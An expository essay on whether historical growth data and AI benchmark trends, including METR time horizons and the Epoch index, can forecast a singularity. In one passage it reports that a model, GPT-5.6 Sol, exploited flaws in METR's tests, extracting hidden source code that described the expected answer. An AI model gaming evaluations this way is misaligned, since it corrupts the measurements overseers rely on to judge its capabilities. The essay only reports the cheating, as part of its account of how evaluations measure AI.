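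Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to a single equation and treated chance more carefully. Earlier authors had mostly drawn a curve through the data and counted the distance from each point as error. Roodman made random shocks part of the history. In a rough form, his model is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock,

where y is gross world product, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ covers steady gains or losses from outside it, such as depreciation. A shock changes y, and therefore changes all later growth. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years delays everything that follows from it. The model then gives a range of possible histories, and Roodman looked for the values that made the recorded history most likely.

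Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. A doubling of world output therefore raised the growth rate by nearly half. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. The model puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 10^−69.

This tiny probability applies only inside the model, which assumes the feedback never changes. Roodman takes the projection as a hint that output might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on.

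He also reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. This fit is too close, because only about a fifth of observations should fall in that band if the model had the right amount of randomness. Recorded history is smoother than the model predicts, which could easily happen if the people who compiled the early figures filled the gaps between a few estimates with smooth curves.

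### One acceleration or separate jumps

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote that the figures for most of the premodern period are too unreliable to show that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy. He also argued that a long period of slow growth followed by a jump at the Industrial Revolution could explain the record about as well as one smooth acceleration.

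The history of the data supports his first complaint. Kremer took most of his premodern populations from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. De Long took his from Kremer, and Hanson took his output series from De Long. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) says that Angus Maddison, the economist who compiled the main rival series, also relied heavily on the atlas for dates before 1500. De Long warned in a paper on Equitable Growth's website that agreement between such estimates does not make them correct.

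The output figures are even weaker. Where De Long had no estimate of income per head, he inferred it from population growth, using a relation that seemed to hold between about 1850 and 1950. For periods filled in this way, a curve fitted to world output is partly fitted to population, so it can't count as independent evidence of acceleration.

Garfinkel's second objection matters more for a forecast. If a single feedback loop drove growth from the beginning of farming through the Industrial Revolution, it might still be operating. But if the Industrial Revolution had separate causes, the historical record shows that growth can jump and gives little reason to expect another jump this century.

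Kremer's table contains some evidence for separate jumps. Population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 500 BCE, starting from 50 million, and by 0.19% a year between 1400 and 1500 CE, starting from 350 million. His simple model makes the growth rate proportional to population, so the later rate should have been seven times the earlier one. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, which uses data up to 2023, the physicist Victor Yakovenko also finds that population grew exponentially at first and hyperbolically only from around 1700, on a curve that becomes infinite in 2030. The early data are too poor for either finding to rule out a single feedback, but the hyperbolic pattern is clear only in about the last three hundred years, so a forecaster can't safely treat twelve thousand years of data as evidence for it.

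The best data come from the past century, and they show no acceleration in the leading economies. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, while still giving some weight to the longer history. Even constant percentage growth may overstate the trend. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested whether total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by the same percentage or by the same amount each year. A constant amount fitted the data better across countries and periods, which means that the percentage rate slowly falls.

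Roodman reasonably argues that two centuries of steady growth could be a pause in a longer acceleration. Standard theory easily explains accelerating growth, since more output pays for more of everything that produces output, including technology. The same theory yields steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some ingredient grows at a fixed rate. But recent growth has fallen well short of a hyperbolic path. A plain hyperbola with B at 0.55 and an end date of 2047 requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, whereas world output had doubled since 2000, growing about 3.7% a year.

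### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus considered ways that better computing might cause runaway growth. He worked out how each should change the economy as growth accelerated, then looked for those changes in economic statistics, mainly for the United States.

One way economic growth could speed up is through demand. Computing becomes cheaper very quickly, while haircuts and nursing don't. If a 10% fall in the price of computing leads people to buy more than 10% more of it, its share of spending rises. Eventually it makes up most of the economy, which then grows as fast as computing does. If people respond less strongly, the share shrinks however fast the technology improves, and overall growth depends increasingly on the slow sectors. Nordhaus found that the response had been weaker, and that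 spending had tended to shift towards industries with slow productivity growth.

The other route is through production. If machines can easily replace workers, output can be invested in more machines, which produce more output without needing more people. The share of income that goes to the owners of capital should then rise, and computers and software should make up a growing share of that capital. Capital per unit of output and productivity should both rise at an increasing pace.

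Nordhaus found that capital's share of income had risen and that information technology had become a larger part of the capital stock. But productivity growth had not accelerated, and neither had the growth of capital relative to output. The two trends that did fit an approaching singularity were also slow, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

His method is less vulnerable to the problem that made the doomsday formula fail. A rising capital share could have many causes, but if productivity and capital per unit of output began to accelerate at the same time, this mechanism would become much more likely. The negative results are harder to interpret. They show that the feedback was weak in the years he studied, which ended before large language models became widespread. They are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion that begins inside a few AI companies, because those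 companies could automate much of their own research before the effect was large enough to appear in national statistics.

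## Curves fitted to computing and AI performance

Forecasters have been most confident when fitting curves to records of computing power and AI performance. These records are much more closely related to the supposed cause of an intelligence explosion than national statistics are, and they are far more precise than estimates of ancient populations.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

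Moore's law covers only the most recent part of this record. Gordon Moore, who later ran Intel, put the doubling time for components on a chip at one year in 1965 and changed it to two years in 1975. Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He accepted that each paradigm reaches a limit, and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest. But he thought engineers would then move to a new paradigm and overall growth would continue.

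His law gives two reasons for this. Engineers use the tools from one stage to build the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers. Cheaper computing also attracts more spending, which speeds up progress further. He put both into a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N total spending on computing. Then

V = aW and W' = bNV,

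where W' is the speed at which knowledge grows and a and b are constants. If spending is constant, W grows in proportion to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate of W does too, and the result is a double exponential. The solution Kurzweil prints contains an algebraic slip, but the curve he fits to the 49 machines is a true double exponential. He says himself that growth would only appear infinite to people with our present limits.

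Kurzweil does more than extrapolate. His model implies that if spending stopped growing, the acceleration would end and a plain exponential would remain. But his evidence doesn't test the model, because the fitted curve depends only on the year and would fit equally well if knowledge and spending worked differently. The model also assumes that a given amount of computation always adds the same amount of knowledge, however advanced the technology is. That assumption largely determines the result, and a chart of computer speeds can't confirm it.

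In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that trends such as Moore's law were approaching the "knee" of the curve, though a knee is only an effect of the chart's scale. In his own figures, for example, the early internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years about a decade later. The later increase affected many more people, but both were fourfold, so the growth rate was the same. The earlier increase looks flat on a chart that goes up to 80 million, where it takes up less than a thousandth of the height, but it looks just as steep as the later one on a chart that goes up to 80,000.

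### Modis and the remaining growth

Modis agrees that an exponential has no knee, but he uses the word for the point at which a growing quantity starts to seriously affect society. He then estimates how much growth an S-curve has left at that point. An exponential that matches the early part of an S-curve is 15% above it by the time the S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, and he thinks most people could tell the two apart from then on. A process that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it.

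He bases the upper limit on examples. By the early 1930s, cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport in the United States, and cumulative US oil production had reached 7% of the ceiling he later fitted to it, leaving room for a 14-fold increase. He concludes that the trends in Kurzweil's book have roughly 7- to 14-fold growth left, too little for a singularity by the middle of this century.

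The upper limit is the weak part of this argument. Modis assumes that nothing can matter much to society while it is far below its final size. But the effect of computers depends on what they can do now, and they could transform an economy even at a millionth of the speed that physics allows. His method also gives very different ceilings depending on the period of data used. His S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion, while the one fitted to data since the time of Christ levels off at 1,750 billion, around the year 2700. He suggests that further S-curves might connect the two, largely conceding that growth can continue after one S-curve ends.

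His forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of US deaths in the 1990s, which it did. A chart he made in the 1980s showed natural gas steadily replacing oil, but coal kept its share. His forecasts for computing did worse. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise at most eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's Poulson chip of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion by 2021, about 18 times as many. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stop at 33% of the population for about a decade, but by 2022 more than 60% of the world's population was online.

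Modis considers another of his forecasts a success. From 15 lists of turning points in the history of the universe, he derived 28 milestones, ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. An exponential fitted to the amount of change per milestone predicted the next ones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, while an S-curve predicted the next one in 2033. Twenty years after first publishing the forecast, Modis wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the exponential's milestones had appeared. But there is no rule for what counts as a milestone, and another historian might well count the large language models of the early 2020s. One of the 15 lists also consisted of Modis's own guesses. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the same series with a hyperbola, so writers have now fitted all three main growth curves to it.

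### Whether new S-curves replace old ones

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that Modis applies it at the wrong level. He writes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that as more machines are added to the chart, a cascade of S-curves appears, one for each paradigm, and innovation joins them into a continuing exponential. Computing had already changed paradigms four times. Modis replied in *There will be no singularity* (2011) that he had studied such cascades and that growth is slow between one S-curve and the next. He also holds that the whole cascade follows a larger S-curve, which has a ceiling too.

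Kurzweil and Modis draw opposite conclusions from shortening cycles of innovation. Kurzweil estimates that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, and takes this as acceleration. In Modis's theory, shorter life cycles are a sign that a technology is aging. If a firm's products start to turn over three times as fast as before, he infers that the technology behind them is about 87% exhausted. Modis expects the gains from each new step to shrink along with the intervals, whereas Kurzweil's argument requires them to stay large.

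To choose between them in advance, a forecaster would have to know whether a new technology can overtake the old one before the old one stalls, how far the new one can improve, and how much work it will take to make it practical. In 2001 Kurzweil argued from causes, naming three-dimensional chips, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing as candidates and putting the physical limits of computation more than a century away. By 2026 none of the more exotic candidates had displaced silicon, although chips had continued to improve. Four past successions are some evidence for a fifth, but each successor relied on different physics, and chip companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the pace.

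### Testing trend lines on 53 technologies

Individual successes and failures are weak evidence of how well extrapolation works. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested it systematically. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and milk, and kept the 53 that showed clear improvement, most of them chemicals. For each technology, they forecast costs from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared the forecasts with what happened. This method, called hindcasting, tests prediction directly, whereas a close fit to old data can be an accident of choosing the curve after seeing the results.

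They treated cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + random shock,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. Shocks are permanent in this model. A bad year isn't made up later, so a forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the recent average change from there. Usually they estimated that average from only the five most recent yearly changes, and then forecast up to twenty years ahead. That gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

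The errors grew almost exactly as the theory predicted. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past changes, the average squared error is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

In the sum τ + τ²/m, the first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second comes from error in the estimated drift. With five past changes, the sum is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast. The typical error grows with the square root of the sum, so it is about nine times larger at twenty years. With 16 past changes, the twenty-year sum falls to 45. When a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, most of the error comes from the estimated drift.

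Such errors can still be small compared with the trend. Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year in the data, a rate that would reduce them by a factor of about 22,000 in twenty years. Applied to the full record, the paper's formula, which also allows for runs of good and bad years, gives a standard error of a factor of about 6 for that projection. An error of that size means reaching a given cost a little under four years early or late, which is impressive for a method that uses only past costs. By comparison, experts for decades underestimated the future cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three.

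Farmer and Lafond's test is the best evidence that extrapolating trends works while conditions hold. It included several technologies whose trends had breaks, but the breaks weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. Using more years of past data also made the forecasts more accurate, as it should if the underlying process is fairly stable.

The test has limits that matter for predicting a singularity. The paper excluded 13 technologies without clear improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, so its results apply only to technologies that are already getting cheaper. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted. None of the 53 technologies did its own research, so even perfectly accurate forecasts would not show what happens when one does. The paper also cites studies which found that computers improved super-exponentially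 over long periods, and suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. These findings support the bend in Kurzweil's chart but not his explanation of it.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared time trends with Wright's law, which has some causal content. Under Wright's law, costs fall as producers gain experience, measured by their cumulative production. Forecasts from cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts from time alone, and both were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. This makes sense if production grows steadily, because the two rules then give nearly the same curve. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly stopped growing or sped up, which is when a forecaster would most need to know which rule was right.

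### METR's time horizons

Since 2025 the most influential curve in AI forecasting has come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records their times. AI systems then attempt each task several times. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon thus has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though it may finish much faster.

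In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at 320 minutes. The estimated doubling time depended heavily on the start date of the data. The last column projects Opus 4.5's horizon one year ahead at each rate.

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 320 minutes, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
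| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Extrapolating the same series by only a year thus gives anything from half a working week to more than two working weeks. The shorter windows might reflect a real acceleration, but they contain fewer models and depend more on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any change in AI. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

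METR itself prefers an exponential, which it found fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings. Modis's two population fits have the same problem.

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates. According to a METR note from that month, the effect was up to 20% for recent models. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, the three forecasts would fall to about 15, 30 and 74 hours, so the correction changes the forecasts much less than the choice of window does.

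By then the tests were becoming too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

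That model could have been an early test of the three trends. It joined the tracker 140 days after Opus 4.5, and in that time the trends would raise a 320-minute horizon to about 9, 11 and 16 hours. The central estimate fits the fastest trend, but the confidence interval includes all three. A METR researcher had already lost confidence in the slowest trend. She had forecast software engineering abilities for the end of 2026, for which the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours. Only about a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts felt much too conservative.

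Cheating added to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's newest evaluations, which add much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important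 Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks its systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart predict. The exponential trend is therefore best supported for well-specified tasks that a computer can score, which are only part of a researcher's work.

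### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure shows one speed-up followed by steady growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many standard tests into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. In Epoch AI's data to 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a similar rate of increase.

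The index's linear rise is compatible with the exponential growth of METR's horizon. The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, so a constant number of points a year could correspond to a constant doubling time in task length. For the same reason, neither trend shows how much useful work a model can do.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a further acceleration in Anthropic's internal data, which it had access to between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company's models, including unreleased ones, were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case is less clear on public models alone, which could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise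 no change of pace. A steady public trend can therefore hide faster progress inside a company, at least while its newest models are unreleased.

### What the trends depend on

All these trends rose while companies put rapidly growing resources into AI. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Computing power grew faster than spending because hardware improved and training runs became longer. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the leading models Epoch AI examined.

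Spending cannot keep growing at that rate for long. If a training run costs $1 billion today, its counterpart in ten years would cost more than $6 trillion, or several per cent of world output. A forecaster who extends the AI trends by a decade therefore assumes either that someone will pay such sums or that something else will replace the extra spending.

A rough calculation assumes that the time horizon depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency, meaning the performance developers get from a given amount of computing. It also assumes that computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, with 2.4-fold coming from spending, and that efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Together these growth rates produce METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days.

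| What stops growing | Doubling time of the horizon | 320 minutes, one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Spending | about 300 days | 12 hours |
| All computing power | about 480 days | 9 hours |

Growth remains exponential in every row, as it does in Kurzweil's model when spending levels off. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because developers find better software partly by running experiments, which also need computing power and staff. The slowdown could not be predicted from METR's chart, because the horizon would follow the old trend until the money ran short.

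Part of the recent speed-up may also come from a change in how companies use their computing power. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the faster trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. Developers could increase this kind of training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power, so the slower pace should return in 2026 or 2027, according to the article. This forecast is more useful than another fitted curve because it gives a cause and a date. METR's November update showed no clear sign of the slowdown, but more than a year of the predicted period remains.

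AI labour could work in the opposite direction. According to Infobae, METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in computing power, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the company's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. If that is right, one of the inputs now depends on the quantity that the trend measures, and forecasts based on past relations between money, computing power and progress will tend to be too low. Outsiders can't check the figure yet, because before the report came out Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

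## Whether data can reveal a runaway before it happens

Better measurement would remove some of the doubt about trends in AI. METR could add longer tasks to its tests, and companies could publish their internal results. But even a perfect record covers only the levels a process has already reached, and a runaway and a plateau differ mainly at higher levels. How early an observer could tell them apart depends on how quickly the curves separate and how noisy the measurements are.

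### Exponentials and S-curves in their early stages

Three hypothetical quantities all start at 1 and at first double about once a year. The first keeps growing exponentially. The second follows a logistic curve and levels off at 1,000. The third grows slightly faster than exponentially, because its growth rate rises by 1.4% with each doubling, and it becomes infinite after 72 years.

| Years | Exponential | Logistic | Runaway |
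|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 10 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 91 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,690 |
| 19.9 | 1 million | 999 | 10.5 million |

The logistic is about 1% below the exponential after tenfold growth and 9% below after hundredfold growth. Gaps of this size are hard to see in the records forecasters use. Von Foerster's formula typically differed from historical population estimates by 7%, and the top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview was more than six times the bottom. If the ceiling were a million instead of 1,000, the logistic would be only 0.01% below the exponential after hundredfold growth. Early data therefore contain the least information about high ceilings, the ones that would allow a singularity.

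Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by writing the speed of an S-curve as

y' = k × H(y) × y,

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling. Early on, H is so close to 1 that the data fix k well but contain almost no information about the ceiling. Past the midpoint the situation reverses, and new data help to fix the ceiling but not k.

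In a logistic curve, H falls in a straight line, so three perfect measurements at any stage would determine the whole curve. Real processes need not be so regular. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves in which H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half its ceiling. Below that point each curve is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would not reveal the ceiling. Similarly, early sales of a new product could contain no information about the later market if the first buyers behave differently from everyone else.

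Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway usually put its midpoint close to the present, and so its ceiling at about twice the current level. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same bias, in which a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and notes that larger measurement errors make it worse. One paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

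METR's time horizons may provide another example. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to them and put the midpoint at June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison was not on equal terms because METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. They accepted that data alone could not rule out either curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 implies a ceiling below about 11 hours. METR's later estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was well above that, so the S-curve's better fit to the earlier data was not a good guide to later results. The estimate doesn't rule out the S-curve, though, because its confidence interval extends below 11 hours.

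### How many improvements an observer would need

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated how much data an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. In their model, AI capability A rises in jumps. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, so an improvement with h = 1 doubles it. The wait for the next improvement is random, but improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to

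A^ε.

The exponent ε is the gain from extra research labour minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If ε is above zero, the model is certain to reach a finite-time singularity, meaning that infinitely many improvements arrive within a finite time. Otherwise, it never reaches one.

Each improvement multiplies the arrival rate by (1 + h)^ε. Li and colleagues use ℓ for the natural logarithm of this factor:

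ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h).

When ℓ is small, each improvement barely speeds up the next. The observer has to choose between two hypotheses. Under steady progress, improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, and capability grows exponentially. Under accelerating progress, the rate rises by the same factor after every improvement. The observer records the first n waiting times and then decides once. To keep the chance of a mistake at 5% or less under either hypothesis, the observer needs about

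n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements. The power of −2/3 comes from the way evidence accumulates. The difference between the two hypotheses grows with every improvement, so later waits are much more informative than early ones, and the total evidence grows roughly as ℓ²n³. If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer therefore needs only four times as many improvements.

As an example, Li and colleagues take ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months from a Cambridge working paper of September 2026. If each improvement doubles capability, ℓ is 0.39 × 0.693, or 0.27, and each doubling takes on average 24% less time than the one before. The formula gives 7.6 improvements before the observer can decide, but it is exact only for very small ℓ, and the full calculation gives nine. Nine doublings take 17.3 months on average, and the singularity is expected at 19.0 months. By the time the observer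 can decide, capability has risen 512-fold and only about 9% of the expected time remains, or roughly seven weeks.

The decision takes so long because the waits are very irregular. Even under steady progress with an average wait of 4.5 months, about one wait in five would be shorter than a month by chance. This irregularity averages out much sooner when progress comes in many small improvements. The table uses the same value of ε and the same initial pace of progress throughout.

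| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision | Rise in capability by then | Share of expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 1% |

With 1% improvements, most of the time is still ahead when the observer decides. So the amount of warning the data could give depends heavily on whether AI progress consists of many small steps or a few large ones. Nobody has measured this, and it isn't obvious how to, because h has no direct real-world counterpart.

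The observer also has unrealistic advantages. They know the initial rate and the exact value of ℓ, they see every improvement when it arrives, and they know that any acceleration began with the first one. Li and colleagues conjecture that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the observer knew only that ℓ was above zero, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because ℓ could be too small to detect with that many. An observer who checked again after each improvement would also need a stricter test to avoid false alarms.

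In practice, people see product releases and papers, and often can't tell which of them count as improvements. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Li and colleagues say their figures illustrate the theorems and do not forecast AI development.

The result still counts against the strong claim about method, because a record of past progress can change the odds between two hypotheses. But the observer can use the record this way only because someone has already specified both processes. The test also distinguishes acceleration from steady progress, which is easier than telling a runaway from an acceleration that later stops.

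### How uncertain the date would remain

Even if we knew that a singularity was coming, we would not know its date. Under the same assumptions, if each improvement is a doubling, the singularity comes between 9.7 and 31.9 months from the start in 90% of cases. If each improvement is 1%, the range is only 15.5 to 17.9 months.

The relative uncertainty doesn't shrink as the date approaches. After any number of doublings, the expected time remaining is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90% of cases fall between 2.1 and 7.1 times. When doublings are expected to take a month, an observer would expect about four more months, with a 90% range of about two to seven. The range in months narrows only because the doublings get shorter.

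This assumes that the forecaster knows ε. If we ignore the randomness of individual improvements, the wait until the singularity is

1/(ε × g),

where g is the current growth rate, about 15% a month in this example. An ε of 0.39 gives 17 months, 0.1 gives more than five years, and 0.01 gives 54 years. Small errors in ε near zero therefore cause huge errors in the date.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution of possible values for ε, based on one published estimate, which gives a 74% chance that ε is above zero. If an explosion happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, but 15% of cases take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of ε just above zero produce such long delays. They caution that the calculation is not evidence for the distribution they assumed. On these figures, someone who ruled out an explosion after five uneventful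 years would be wrong in about one in seven of the cases where one was coming.

### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the problem is more basic when nobody knows the form of the growth law. Let f(A) be the speed at which capability grows when it has reached level A. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). The time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these small times over all levels above the starting point A₀:

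t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A finite-time singularity occurs if and only if the sum is finite and f stays above zero. The sum includes every level up to infinity, but any record stops at some finite level, so the returns seen over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out that growth will diverge. A forecaster can reach a conclusion only by assuming something about f at higher levels.

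In the earlier example of the third world, growth was hyperbolic until the supply of new researchers ran out. Such a change could come very late. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a speed equal to its own square reaches 1,000 at time 0.999 and becomes infinite at time 1. If its proportional growth rate instead stops rising at 1,000, the quantity reaches only 2,718 at time 1 and never becomes infinite. Returns can also be poor for a long period and then become good enough to produce a singularity.

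Ord treats measured returns as limited evidence, because they cover only part of the range. If a 1% rise in capability raises the speed of progress by more than 1%, he counts this as evidence for an explosion, and if it raises the speed by less than 1%, as evidence against. This supports the weak version of the claim about method, in which trends are evidence but not enough to decide the question.

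His other negative result concerns rising growth rates. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In many economic models this would count as hyperbolic growth, because all super-exponential growth in those models is hyperbolic. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows a curve of the form e^(0.05t²), which grows enormously but stays finite at every date.

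A hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a finite time, can at first look very similar to a curve that stays finite. For example, a hyperbolic curve might have growth rates of 10%, 15% and 30% a month in three successive monthly readings, while another curve has rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. By the next month, the hyperbolic curve has become infinite, while the other is growing at only 40% a month. The first three readings differ only in the second, by five percentage points, which is well within the error of most measures of AI capability.

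### Scales that change the shape

Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the units. An Elo rating, which researchers use to compare chess programs as well as human players, is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, adjusted by some constants. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

A chess program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Ord objects to claims that chess programs have improved only linearly, because the same games support either description. AI benchmarks have the same problem. Every tenfold rise in the time horizon covers the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going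 from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, but it can't remove a finite-time singularity. If a quantity grows without bound before some date, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale therefore matters less for whether growth diverges in finite time than for whether it is accelerating.

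Some changes of measure do remove a singularity. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. Suppose a machine fails once every ten hours, or 0.1 times an hour, and its makers reduce this rate by 0.01 each month. The time between failures rises from 10 hours to about 11, then 12.5, reaches 100 hours after nine months and becomes infinite after ten. This is an exact hyperbola, but the failure rate has only fallen steadily to zero. Physicists call a singularity that depends on the choice of measure a coordinate singularity.

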